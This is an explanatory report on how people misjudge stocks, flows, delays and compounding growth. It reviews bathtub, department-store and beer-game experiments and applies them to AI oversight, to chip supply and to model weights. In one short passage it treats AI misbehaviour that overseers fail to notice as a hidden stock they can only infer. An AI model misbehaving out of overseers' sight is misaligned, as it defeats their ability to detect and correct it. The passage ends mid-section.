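# Errors in Reasoning about Accumulation, Delay and Compounding Growth, and Their Bearing on Judgments of AI Capability and Oversight

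## What are stocks, flows and delays, and what accumulates in AI?

A stock is a quantity that can be measured at a single moment and that builds up or drains over time, such as the water in a tub, the money in an account or the chips running in the world's data centres. A flow is the amount added to or removed from a stock per unit of time, such as a minute or a year. Both terms are used in system dynamics, a method of modelling change over time that the engineer Jay Forrester founded. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy, 2023) lists accumulation and delay among the method's defining features, along with feedback, in which a stock affects its own flows.

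Experiments since the 1970s show that people, including highly educated ones, misjudge how quantities accumulate, how delays work and how fast compounding growth is. This report is about whether those errors could mislead the people who make decisions about AI (regulators, the heads of laboratories, and the staff who test and monitor AI systems), and what would reduce them. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public working on tasks unrelated to AI. Applying a finding about how students judge a bathtub or a savings account to how regulators judge a build-up of chips always requires an inference.

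### The bathtub and its equation

Water enters a tub through the tap (the inflow) and leaves through the drain (the outflow). The net flow is the inflow minus the outflow. The amount of water at any time is whatever was there at the start plus all the net flow since:

stock at time T = starting stock + the sum of (inflow − outflow) over every period up to T

The only changes in continuous time are that the sum becomes an integral and the net flow becomes the derivative of the stock. Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, a textbook chapter on system dynamics, stresses that the bathtub picture and the integral equation contain exactly the same information.

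Suppose a tub holds 50 litres, the drain lets out 8 litres a minute, and someone slowly closes the tap.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Net flow (litres) | Water at end of minute (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | +12 | 62 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | +10 | 72 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | +8 | 80 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | +6 | 86 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | +4 | 90 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | +2 | 92 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 92 |
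| 8 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 90 |

The inflow falls every minute, yet the water rises for six minutes, ending 84% higher than it started. It stops rising only when the inflow has dropped to match the outflow. Someone who watched only the tap would see a steady decline and might guess that the water was falling too. Psychologists call this the correlation heuristic, the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its flows. It is one form of stock-flow failure, the failure to correctly infer a stock's behavior from its inflow and outflow.

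Beyond the bathtub example, it can be hard to tell stocks from flows. Sterman offers two checks. The first is to imagine a photograph of the world, in which stocks could still be counted but flows would disappear. The second is to look at the units, since a flow is always measured per unit of time, such as per day or per year. The US federal deficit, measured in dollars per year, is a flow into the federal debt, so the debt can still grow if the government halves the deficit. Sterman finds many politicians unclear on the distinction between deficit and debt.

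Sterman cites United Nations estimates for 1998, when 33.4 million people were living with HIV, 5.8 million a year were becoming infected and 2.5 million a year were dying of AIDS. The stock of people living with HIV was therefore growing by 3.3 million a year. Even if new infections had dropped by 40%, a major public health success, the stock would still have grown by about a million a year at the same death rate.

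Stocks also outlast the flows that filled them. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but decades later the lead was still on the walls of inner-city housing, because the ban stopped new lead paint from being applied but did not remove what was already there.

### Delays

A delay is a process whose output lags behind its input. Every delay contains a stock, which is whatever has gone in and not yet come out. The Systems Thinker's *Delays* gives the example of a shower, where the hot water comes late because the pipe holds a stock of cold water that has to leave first. In Sterman's example, a couple posts 1,000 wedding invitations at once. The stock of letters in transit jumps by 1,000 and begins to fall only when the first invitations arrive.

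When the invitations arrive depends on the kind of delay. In a fixed delay, or pipeline delay, every item takes the same time. If the post takes exactly four days, all 1,000 invitations arrive together after four days. In other kinds of delay, the times vary around a mean. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, describes the exponential delay, in which the output closes the gap to its target gradually. With an exponential delay averaging four days, about 220 invitations would arrive on the first day and about 630 by the end of the fourth, and some 135 would still be in the post after eight. By the end of day three, none would have arrived under the fixed delay and more than 500 under the exponential one, though the average delay is the same.

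When inflow and outflow balance, the stock in transit equals the flow times the average time each item spends there, a relation that Ford lists as Little's law. If people post 250 letters a day and each takes four days to arrive, 1,000 letters are always in the post. If delivery slows to eight days, the number settles at 2,000, even though people still post 250 a day.

In business and construction, the supply line is the stock of things that someone has ordered or begun but that have not yet arrived. Several years pass between a decision to build offices and the day tenants move in, and buildings still under construction are easy to overlook.

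Information is also delayed. A flow can't be observed at an instant, so a firm has to add up its shipments over a day or a month to calculate a rate, and the more erratic the shipments, the longer it must count to get a meaningful figure. The report then has to reach the manager, who has to believe it. The inflow continues throughout the delay in any corrective process, which course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare divide into the time to measure and report a problem, the time to decide, and the time for the action to work.

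### Feedback and the shapes of growth

Feedback arises when a change in a stock affects that stock's own inflow or outflow. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change, as when a larger population has more children and so grows further. A balancing loop counters it, as when a larger population leaves less food for each person and the birth rate drops. Naugle and colleagues explain that every feedback loop must include at least one stock, because without something that takes time to fill, a variable would need to have several values at once.

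These loops produce the growth curves that matter for AI. Growth is linear when the net flow is constant. A stock of 100 that gains 50 a year reaches 600 after ten years. Growth is exponential when a reinforcing loop dominates and keeps the net flow proportional to the stock. A stock of 100 that gains 50% a year also reaches 150 after one year, but it reaches about 5,770 after ten. The speed of exponential growth is usually expressed as the time the stock takes to double, called the doubling time, which here is about 1.7 years. S-shaped growth starts out exponential, then levels off towards a ceiling as a balancing loop becomes stronger than the reinforcing one. New products often spread this way, quickly while most people have yet to buy them and more slowly when few buyers are left.

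A run of doublings is good evidence that a reinforcing loop dominates for now, but it gives little indication of when a balancing loop will take over, because an S-curve and an exponential look alike early on.

Both kinds of loop are at work in the AI industry. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how fast-growing revenue lets OpenAI and Anthropic pay for more computing power, which supports better models and more sales. This growth could slow if the leading laboratories come to use most of the world's supply, because keeping up fourfold yearly growth in computing power would then mean more than doubling worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and Epoch AI thinks such increases are feasible only if AI itself starts to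 speed up the economy dramatically.

### What accumulates in AI

Five quantities in AI fit the bathtub picture reasonably well. Model weights, in the third row, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

| Stock | Inflow | Outflow | Who measures what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power | Chips delivered and switched on | Chips retired or broken | Epoch AI estimates the inflow from sales, and the stock by adding sales up |
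| AI systems in use | New deployments and new users | Withdrawn systems, departing users | Companies publish user numbers, a partial measure of the stock |
| Released model weights | New releases and fresh copies | Deleted copies | Observers can count public releases (a flow), but not private copies |
| Undetected misbehaviour | Misbehaviour that nobody notices at the time | Discoveries | Overseers can count discoveries, the outflow; they have to infer the stock |
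| Trained evaluators | Hiring and training | Departures | Employers know their own headcounts; a worldwide total would need someone to add them up |

The entries for weights, misbehaviour and evaluators say what someone could count. Whether anyone keeps a regular tally of them is less clear.

Computing power is the best-documented stock in AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing their rated operations per second. The figures are estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, so the figures are a running total of the inflow rather than a measure of the stock. The difference matters little while sales grow so fast that most of the total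 is under two years old, but it would matter much more if sales levelled off.

Chips that have been sold but not yet installed also form a supply line. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. So between a fifth and two fifths of the computing power sold may not yet have been in use by any AI system.

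The same numbers show how much a stock can grow even when the flow into it is constant. A rise from 16 to 20 million in one quarter implies sales of about 4 million. If sales had stayed at that level through 2026, the total would have reached 36 million by the end of the year, 80% more. But sales did not stay flat. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. Each year's additions to the total have still been far larger than the last, so it would be a mistake to read the slower growth rate as meaning that less new capacity is arriving.

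The outflows differ for the other rows in the table. Released weights have almost no outflow. Sterman distinguishes material, which leaves one place when it moves to another, from information, which people can use without using it up. Weights are information in this sense, because a download creates a new copy and leaves the original in place. A developer who takes a model off its website stops one source of new copies, but the existing copies remain, as with lead paint.

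When a laboratory hires an evaluator away from a government institute, the laboratory's stock of evaluators rises by one and the institute's falls by one, so the total stays the same. The total grows only when new people are trained. A surge of hiring announcements can therefore make it seem that total oversight capacity (the evaluation, monitoring and enforcement that overseers can carry out in a given period) has grown more than it has.

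Discoveries of AI misbehaviour are the flow out of the stock of undiscovered misbehaviour, and overseers can see this flow but not the flow in. When there are few discoveries in a month, AI systems might be behaving better or overseers might be detecting a smaller share of the misbehaviour, and overseers can't tell which from the count alone.

### Is capability a stock?

People often speak of AI capability as something that accumulates, and in some respects it does resemble a stock. It exists at a moment and persists until something changes it, and Sterman counts intangible things such as beliefs and morale as stocks. But researchers can't measure capability the way they would measure water in litres. They use either an index of test results or the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI (2025) makes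 by combining many benchmarks. Its best score rose from 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends.

A "stock" of AI capability is only an analogy, because index points do not add up as quantities of water do. Two models that score 87 do not make one that scores 174. If a second laboratory reaches 174, the first loses nothing, and the best score in the world stays the same. The accumulation equation is useful for a bathtub because one can measure the inflow and the drain separately and predict the water level from them. "Capability gained this year" is only the difference between two index readings, so adding it to the earlier reading just returns the later one. The things that help to produce capability, especially chips, are literally stocks, but they are only loosely linked to what they produce. Epoch AI found that the capacity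 to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The shape of the growth also depends on the scale. The index has no natural zero, so the rise from 122 to 174 does not mean 43% more capability. Measured by task length, progress looks like repeated doubling, every four months according to Globaia. The same series of models can show a steady climb in index points and a steady doubling of task length, so someone who has seen only the first chart may judge the speed of AI progress quite differently from someone who has seen only the second.

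## How badly do people misjudge accumulation, and is the failure real?

The last column of the bathtub table above gave the water level. Experimenters who study accumulation leave that column out, show people the inflow and the outflow, and ask how the stock changes.

In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman published an experiment that other researchers have since repeated with many groups of students. They showed graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub, with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. In one version, the drain runs at a constant rate, say 50 litres a minute, while the tap switches every four minutes between a high and a low setting, say 75 and 25. The water then rises by 25 litres a minute for four minutes, falls by 25 a minute for the next four, and so on, so the correct sketch is a zigzag of straight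 lines. Fewer than half of the students answered correctly, according to *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009), which reports a series of follow-up experiments to find out why.

### The department store

A bad sketch might only show that someone is bad at drawing graphs. Sterman's department store task, from 2002, requires no drawing. People see a graph with two lines, one for the number of customers entering a store each minute and one for the number leaving, over 30 minutes. They then say when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the most people were in the store, and when the fewest were. For each question they can also tick a box marked "can't be determined".

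The task requires no arithmetic. The store fills whenever the entering line is above the leaving line and empties whenever it is below. The entering line is above until minute 13 and below from then on, so the store is fullest at minute 13. It must be emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines before minute 13 is the number of customers the store gained, and the area after minute 13 is the number it lost. The second area is clearly larger, so the store is emptiest at the end, minute 30.

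The starting number of customers doesn't affect when the store has the fewest, though many people think it does. Let S be the starting number and A the gain up to minute 13. The designers made the later loss twice the earlier gain, so the store holds S + A customers at its peak and S + A − 2A = S − A at the end. That is A fewer than at the start, so the end is the lowest point for any value of S.

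Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 graduate students, most of them MBA students, at the start of a course at MIT's business school. All had studied calculus, 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 40% already had a graduate degree. The researchers accepted any answer within a minute of the right one. Nearly all the students found when the most people entered the store (96%) and when the most people left (95%), but only 44% found when it was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest.

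| Answer given | What happens then | Chose it as the fullest moment | Chose it as the emptiest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | The graph begins | 0% | 7% |
| Minute 4 | Most people enter | 3% | 1% |
| Minute 8 | Entries exceed exits by the most | 29% | 0% |
| Minute 13 | The lines cross | **44%** | 2% |
| Minute 17 | Exits exceed entries by the most | 3% | 29% |
| Minute 21 | Most people leave | 1% | 2% |
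| Minute 30 | The graph ends | 1% | **31%** |
| "Can't be determined" | | 17% | 25% |

Very few students thought the store was fullest when the most people were entering. Most seem to have known they had to compare the lines for people entering and leaving. But nearly 30% then chose minute 8, when the gap between the lines is largest. This is like thinking a car is farthest along its route when it is going fastest. The store is filling fastest at minute 8, but it keeps filling for another five minutes.

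### Attempts to make the failure go away

Many students still failed when the task contained less information. For another 271 students on the same course, Cronin and colleagues shortened the period from half an hour to 12 minutes and cut the largest flow from nearly 40 people a minute to 15. They showed these data as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. Students with the table could see that the store gained 1, 5, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 0 customers in the first seven minutes and then lost 2, 9, 4, 5 and 4, yet only 54% of them found when the store was fullest and 45% when it was emptiest. The figures were 47% and 42% with the text, and 52% and 41% with the line graph.

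The bar graph did best, at 69% and 55%. The researchers treated its advantage over the line graph as weak at most, because it could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07 for the fullest moment and 0.16 for the emptiest). But each group had only about 64 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of moderate size. It does rule out graphs as the only cause of the errors, since people did no better without a graph.

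The format changed the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes. Among students who got the fullest moment wrong, 44% of those with the line graph chose the peak of the net flow, compared with 16% with the bar graph, 3% with the table and 6% with the text. The peak of the net flow is hard to see in a column of numbers. Without an obvious peak to pick, students mostly said the answer could not be determined or chose another minute.

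A more familiar setting did not help either, although the evidence is limited. Cronin and colleagues showed the same two lines to 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student was told that the lines represented people in a store, water in a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars, where the stock is the distance between the cars. Overall, 28% correctly identified when the stock was largest and 26% when it was smallest. Only 13 students had the bathtub version, and three of them identified when the tub was fullest. With groups this small, only a very large benefit from a familiar setting would have been noticeable.

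Lack of effort could also explain the errors. The researchers told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as they had all four answers right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. The task normally takes less than ten minutes, so they could save most of an hour. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest moment and 13% the emptiest, no better than a comparison group with no incentive. An experimenter then marked which answers were wrong, without explaining why, and the students tried again. Of the 27 who had missed the fullest moment, four got it on the second attempt. Students took 4.6 attempts on average to get both stock questions right, and for each question, five or six students never did.

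Those 4.6 attempts may overstate how well the students understood the problem. The graph has only a handful of notable points (the start, the end, the crossing and a few peaks), so someone who understood nothing could try them one by one and eventually find the right answer. Many students expressed disbelief when told they were wrong, which suggests that they had been confident in their answers rather than careless.

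Cronin and colleagues tested whether the students understood accumulation but did not realise that it applied to the task. They gave 37 other undergraduates a warm-up problem in which ten people enter an initially empty store every minute and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Nearly half (18 of 37) got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the correct net flow but not the stock.

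All 37 then did a five-minute department store task, and 27% identified when the store was fullest and 38% when it was emptiest. Similar students without the warm-up had scored 8% and 16%, so the warm-up probably helped somewhat. Of the 19 who had done the warm-up correctly, 53% found the fullest moment and 68% the emptiest, while of the other 18, none found the fullest and one found the emptiest. About half of these students, then, seem to have had no knowledge of accumulation that a reminder could bring to mind. The rest could keep a running total when told to, but many did not think to do so a few minutes later.

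### Drawing the stock in the shape of the flow

An answer like "minute 8" is compatible with the correlation heuristic, but it doesn't show what someone thinks the stock does in the other 29 minutes. Cronin and colleagues therefore returned to sketching for their last experiment. They gave each of 282 MIT students one of eight pairs of flows, with no numbers on the vertical axis, and asked them to draw the number of people in the store. A sketch counted as correct if it rose, fell and curved in the right places. Overall, 54% were correct, and 71% of the wrong sketches had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

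| Flows | What the stock does | Wrong sketches | Common mistake, as a share of wrong sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant, more people leaving | Falls in a straight line | 17% | Flat line (33%) |
| Entries rise but stay below exits | Falls more and more slowly | 42% | Rising line, like the entries (44%) |
| Entries fall but stay above exits | Rises more and more slowly | 44% | Straight rising line (47%) or straight falling line (33%) |
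| Entries start level with exits and rise steadily | Rises faster and faster | 56% | Straight rising line (89%) |
| Entries start level with exits and follow an S-curve | Rises faster and faster, then steadily | 81% | S-curve (89%) |

Getting the direction of the stock wrong is a worse mistake than getting its shape wrong, and less common. A student who draws a straight rising line where the stock curves upwards has understood that the store is filling, and has missed only that it is filling faster and faster. When entries rose but stayed below exits, about 18% of all the students drew the store filling while it was emptying. When entries fell but stayed above exits, about 15% drew it emptying while it was filling. The 46% who failed overall therefore include many who could have said correctly whether the stock was rising or falling.

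The S-curve in the last row is the most worrying case. The inflow climbs and then levels off at a high rate, so the stock grows fastest once the inflow has stopped changing. But about 72% of the students drew the stock levelling off too.

### When the heuristic works

The correlation heuristic gives the right answer in one case, when the net flow grows exponentially. If the flow is proportional to e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time, the stock is proportional to e^(gt)/g, which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. The exponential is the only function that keeps its shape when integrated.

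When a flow doubles every year, the stock it feeds also comes close to doubling, but the resemblance ends once the flow stops growing. Additions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 take an empty stock to 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. If the additions then stay at 16, the stock keeps climbing steeply, to 47, 63 and 79. If they instead halve each year, to 8, 4 and 2, the stock still grows, to 39, 43 and 45. Someone who had learned from the first five years that the stock looks like the flow would be wrong in either case.

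Cronin and colleagues note that many economic quantities grow roughly exponentially, which gives people plenty of practice with the case where the mistake does no harm. For example, the US federal deficit and the federal debt had a correlation of 0.80 between 1950 and 2005. The researchers also suspect that schools may strengthen the tendency, because children do so many exercises in which one quantity is proportional to another. Both are plausible explanations of the heuristic's origin, but the experiments tested neither.

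The exception matters for AI because, while chip sales keep growing by a large percentage each year, anyone who assumes that installed computing power follows the sales curve will get its shape roughly right. If that growth slowed, they would start to get the shape wrong. This is an inference from experiments that asked students about shops, not chips.

### Emissions and carbon dioxide

Most of the policy interest in stock-flow failure comes from climate change. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, argued that adults' ideas about the atmosphere violate the conservation of matter. In their task, people read a short explanation of how burning fossil fuels adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and how plants and the oceans absorb it. They see one graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide rising and then leveling off by 2100, and another of past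 emissions and absorption. They then sketch the future emissions and absorption that would make the amount in the atmosphere level off.

Emissions have to fall until they equal absorption for the amount in the atmosphere to stop rising. People typically draw emissions that rise and then level off, as the line for the atmosphere does, but stay above absorption throughout. Cronin and colleagues compare this to believing that a tub that always fills faster than it drains will never overflow.

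When the paper was written, emissions were roughly double the rate at which natural processes removed greenhouse gases. If emissions are 100 units a year and removal is 50, the atmosphere gains 50 units a year. Cutting emissions by 30% would still leave a gain of 20. If removal stayed at 50, emissions would have to halve before the amount in the atmosphere stopped rising. Someone who expects that amount to follow emissions would think that holding emissions steady is enough to stop the rise.

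Evidence that people make this mistake doesn't show that it makes them complacent about climate policy. People can oppose emission cuts for many reasons, and correcting the mistake may not change what they want governments to do.

### Is the format to blame?

The psychologists Helen Fischer and Christina Degen argued at a 2012 conference that the experiments mostly measured how well people handle graphs and numbers. They later published a version of this argument with Joachim Funke. Hämäläinen and colleagues made a similar argument in 2013 about the experiments' wording and graphs.

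In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen object to how Cronin and colleagues ruled out trouble with graphs as an explanation. Finding when the most people entered the store takes no real understanding of a graph, since one only has to pick the highest point on a line. Reading a graph is also easier than drawing one, and much of the earlier evidence came from tasks that required drawing. The text version was also full of numbers, which might have led people to calculate instead of looking for the simple underlying rule.

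Their own experiment had 277 participants aged 18 to 75, drawn from students and the general public. One group did sketching tasks like the carbon dioxide one, but about clubs, shops, parties and a squirrel's nuts. In the original format, only 16% succeeded. When Fischer and Degen either added the starting stock to the instructions or drew the outflow up to that point as a line instead of a single dot, success rose to about 30%. With both changes it reached 40%. Success rose more on the text version of the department store task, from 40% to 80%, when people learned that the store started with 32 customers. But that comparison involved only 30 people, with 6 of 15 succeeding without the starting number and 12 of 15 with it.

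As the algebra above shows, nobody needs the starting number to say when the store is fullest. Fischer and Degen conclude that providing this number only made it easier to calculate a running total and gave people no insight into accumulation. By the same reasoning, they say, low scores in the original format don't show a lack of understanding.

Their strongest evidence against the sketching tasks comes from 107 participants who answered the same question twice, first in words and then by drawing. 89% could say how inflow and outflow must compare for the stock to fall or stay constant, but only 57% could then draw what they had said. When the stock had to stay constant, which requires the two flows to be equal, 22% drew two parallel lines some distance apart, apparently taking "equal" to mean "going the same way". On the carbon dioxide task, this drawing would count as a belief that emissions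 can exceed absorption forever, although the person who drew it may not believe this.

Finally, Fischer and Degen asked questions with no graphs and few or no numbers. In one, water is running into a bathtub with a leaky drain, and after ten minutes you are happy with the level. Asked whether to open the tap a little, leave it alone or close it a little to keep the level there, 98% correctly chose to close it. On a similar question about a piggy bank, 90% were right, and 70% were right about whether the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would still rise after a given cut in emissions.

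Fischer and Degen conclude that people do understand accumulation and that the failure is specific to one kind of task. They argue that the verbal questions are not too easy, because each has one stock, one inflow and one outflow, as the original tasks do.

That defence leaves out a difference between the tasks. In the department store the flows keep changing, and the tempting wrong answer (the moment of greatest net flow) comes several minutes before the right one. The verbal bathtub question has no such trap, because you only need to know that a rising level will keep rising unless you turn the tap down. The carbon dioxide question, on which people did worst, does have one, because the inflow falls while the stock keeps rising. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. On a question with three options, 70% of people would answer correctly if 55% knew the answer and the rest guessed.

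One of Fischer and Degen's results also supports their opponents. They suspected that the original task led people to copy the stock's shape because the inflow and the stock were both rising. So they made a version in which the inflow fell while the stock rose, which was a strong hint that the two need not match. Success rates barely differed, at about 16% and 17%. They accept that, at least in tasks with graphs, people seem to match patterns whether or not the task encourages it.

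### Can people see the areas?

If people fail because they can't judge the irregular areas between two lines, people who judge areas better should fail less often. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested this with 957 people recruited online. They drew 18 versions of the department store graph, moving the point where the lines cross and making one area two, three or four times as large as the other. Participants first said which area was larger in each of the 18 graphs, then answered the four usual questions about one of them.

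Participants judged areas correctly about 98% of the time, but only 18% of them identified when the store was fullest, and 13% when it was emptiest. Changing the graph made no detectable difference to those scores, and nor did a person's accuracy in judging areas. The statistical analysis favoured no relationship over some relationship by a factor of at least 19.

This shows that people can make out the graph, but it only partly answers the objection, because someone can see that an area is larger without knowing that it represents people who have left a store. Whether that is a failure to understand graphs or accumulation is partly a matter of definition. The table and text versions separate the two better because they have no areas to interpret, and about half of the MIT students still failed on them.

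The online participants did much worse than the MIT students, which Gonzalez and colleagues think may reflect differences in education and setting. The correlation heuristic was still the most common source of error about when the total was highest. Of 782 wrong answers, 403 named the peak of the inflow or net inflow, and another 255 were "can't be determined".

Fischer and Gonzalez started on different sides of the dispute but later worked together. In 2016 they reported that people did better when a warm-up exercise had led them to look at a whole figure before its details, and when the questions were about the overall trend. So wording does matter, as Fischer had argued, partly because it affects which features of the graph people look at.

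### Thinking aloud

In a 2014 study, Korzilius and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they worked. Most concentrated on the peaks of the two lines and the differences between them, according to a summary by Gonzalez and colleagues.

For *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021) filmed 40 trainee mathematics teachers at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Six answered all four department store questions correctly at the first attempt. Another eight did so after being told they had made a mistake, and the other 26 never did. The bathtub task was easier. Twenty students got it right at the first attempt and seven more at the second.

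The researchers sorted the students' plans by what the students paid attention to. Eight students had muddled plans or looked at only one of the flows. One of these eight thought the most people were inside at minute 4 because that was when the most people entered. Another 21 compared the two flows but looked for the largest or smallest gap between them. The remaining 11 planned to add up the gaps or compare the areas, and nine of them solved the task, so students who had the right idea could usually carry it out.

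Some students found the right idea partway through. One who had been looking for peaks remarked, "I am just focusing on the extremes", and decided to add up the differences instead. Eight of the successful students began by looking for the biggest gap and then noticed that the lines crossed. The films fit well with Cronin and colleagues' earlier suggestion that stock-flow problems resemble insight problems, which are very hard until one sees them in the right way and easy after that.

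The think-aloud responses also help explain the "can't be determined" answers. One student objected that the graph showed how many people came and went, but not how many were in the store. This agrees with Fischer and Degen's experiment. Some people believe they can't say when a stock peaks unless they know its initial size, and giving them that number removes the obstacle. Their belief is still a misconception, but a milder one than thinking that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow.

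On the department store task, 36 of the 40 students didn't try to check their answer. Aşık and Doğança Küçük think that weak planning and checking may explain stock-flow failure. That is possible, but we can't tell from the films, because a student who doesn't understand accumulation will also find it hard to make a good plan or to know what to check.

### How much of the failure survives

| Task and format | Participants | Correct |
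|---|---|---|
| Fullest moment, original line graph | 173 MIT students | 44% |
| Fullest moment, shorter bar graph | 64 MIT students | 69% |
| Fullest moment, shorter table | 78 MIT students | 54% |
| Fullest moment, line graphs of 18 kinds | 957 people online | 18% |
| Sketch of flows, original format | Heidelberg sample | 16% |
| Sketch of flows, with starting stock and both lines | Heidelberg sample | 40% |
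| Department store text, with starting stock | 15 people in Heidelberg | 80% |
| Bathtub question in words | Heidelberg sample | 98% |
| Carbon dioxide question in words | Heidelberg sample | 70% |

The samples differ too much to subtract one row from another, but the range is wide enough to rule out both extreme views. Almost everybody knows that a tub fills when more water comes in than goes out, so people do have some concept of accumulation. The sketching tasks exaggerate the problem, because some people who can give the right answer in words can't draw it.

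Much of the failure remains. Even with the better formats, roughly a third to a half of highly educated students make mistakes when they have to follow a stock from numbers or charts as its flows change. The share is higher in less educated groups. The 80% success rate among people given a starting number might lower that estimate, but that result came from 15 people and needs repeating with far more.

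Pictures may work better than graphs or tables. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking* (2013), researchers drew each flow as the amount it adds or removes per unit of time, and performance improved. A follow-up, *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, describes this as the only format change until then that had helped rather strongly. The improvement fits the warm-up experiment, in which many students answered a question about a stock with a flow.

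Even if a perfect format existed, people would still have to decide from the formats they get. Spiller and colleagues (2019), in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, argue that people can reach different judgments from the same data depending on whether they see stocks or flows, even when they don't have to convert flows into a stock. Those who oversee AI mostly get counts and charts, such as chips sold per quarter or incidents found per month, so in that respect their situation is closer to the department store task than to the verbal bathtub task.

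They do have advantages that the students lacked, including spreadsheets, colleagues and more than ten minutes to work. A spreadsheet can add up a column correctly, but someone has to think of doing so, and the warm-up experiment suggests that people may not. Of the 19 students who had just kept a correct running total because the instructions told them to, nine could not say when the next store was fullest.

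## What goes wrong when delays and feedback are added?

In the department store task, people only had to describe a stock. A warehouse manager also has to control one, usually with orders that take time to arrive, and those orders may change the conditions that prompted them. Researchers study this with simulations in which a participant runs a firm or an economy, makes a decision, sees the result and decides again, often for 30 rounds or more. They compare the participant's total costs, or total distance from a target, with a benchmark, the score that a good decision rule would have earned in the same simulation.

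### Ordering the same thing four times

Suppose a manager wants 100 units in stock and has 60. Nobody is using any up, and deliveries take four weeks. Every week the manager counts the units on the shelf and orders enough to reach 100.

| Week | In stock | Ordered this week | On order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
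| 5 | 100 | 0 | 120 |
| 6 | 140 | 0 | 80 |
| 7 | 180 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 220 | 0 | 0 |

The manager stops ordering in week 5, when the shelf holds 100 units, but another 120 are already on their way, so the stock rises to 220. A manager who counted the units in transit would have ordered 40 in the first week and nothing after that, and ended with 100.

The first manager neglected the supply line. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

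Ordering more cautiously limits the overshoot. If the manager still ignores the supply line but orders only a quarter of the gap each week, the stock takes until week 8 to reach 100, three weeks longer than before, and ends at 115.

### The beer distribution game

The best-known experiment on supply lines uses a board game that MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and move pennies representing cases of beer along the board. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing how much beer customers want, delivers it if possible, and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which brews the beer. Everyone but the factory waits at least four weeks for an order to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out.

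A case in stock costs its holder 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost down, but its members aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 on.

Sterman collected records of 48 games and kept the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors. The 44 players in those 11 games were MIT students and business executives. Games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the selection probably makes the players look a little better than they were. The average team still had costs of $2,028, against a benchmark of $204.

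| | Peak orders (cases a week) | Week of peak orders | Largest backlog (cases) | Largest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | | | | |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

In the beer distribution game, customers doubled their orders once, and the factory's orders rose eightfold. Researchers call this growth in the swings from one supplier to the next the bullwhip effect. Players typically ran out of beer and kept increasing their orders. By weeks 20 to 25, the average player owed 35 cases. Then the beer arrived, and about five weeks later the average player had 40 unsold cases.

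After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing, and many were shocked to see the real figures. Sterman concludes that people blame outside events for swings that their own decisions produce. That seems right for the team as a whole, but a player at the factory had some excuse, because the orders arriving there did surge and collapse.

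### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players start from the orders they expect to receive, then adjust for any gap in their stock and for what they have already ordered:

orders = expected incoming orders + a × (target stock − stock) + b × (target supply line − supply line)

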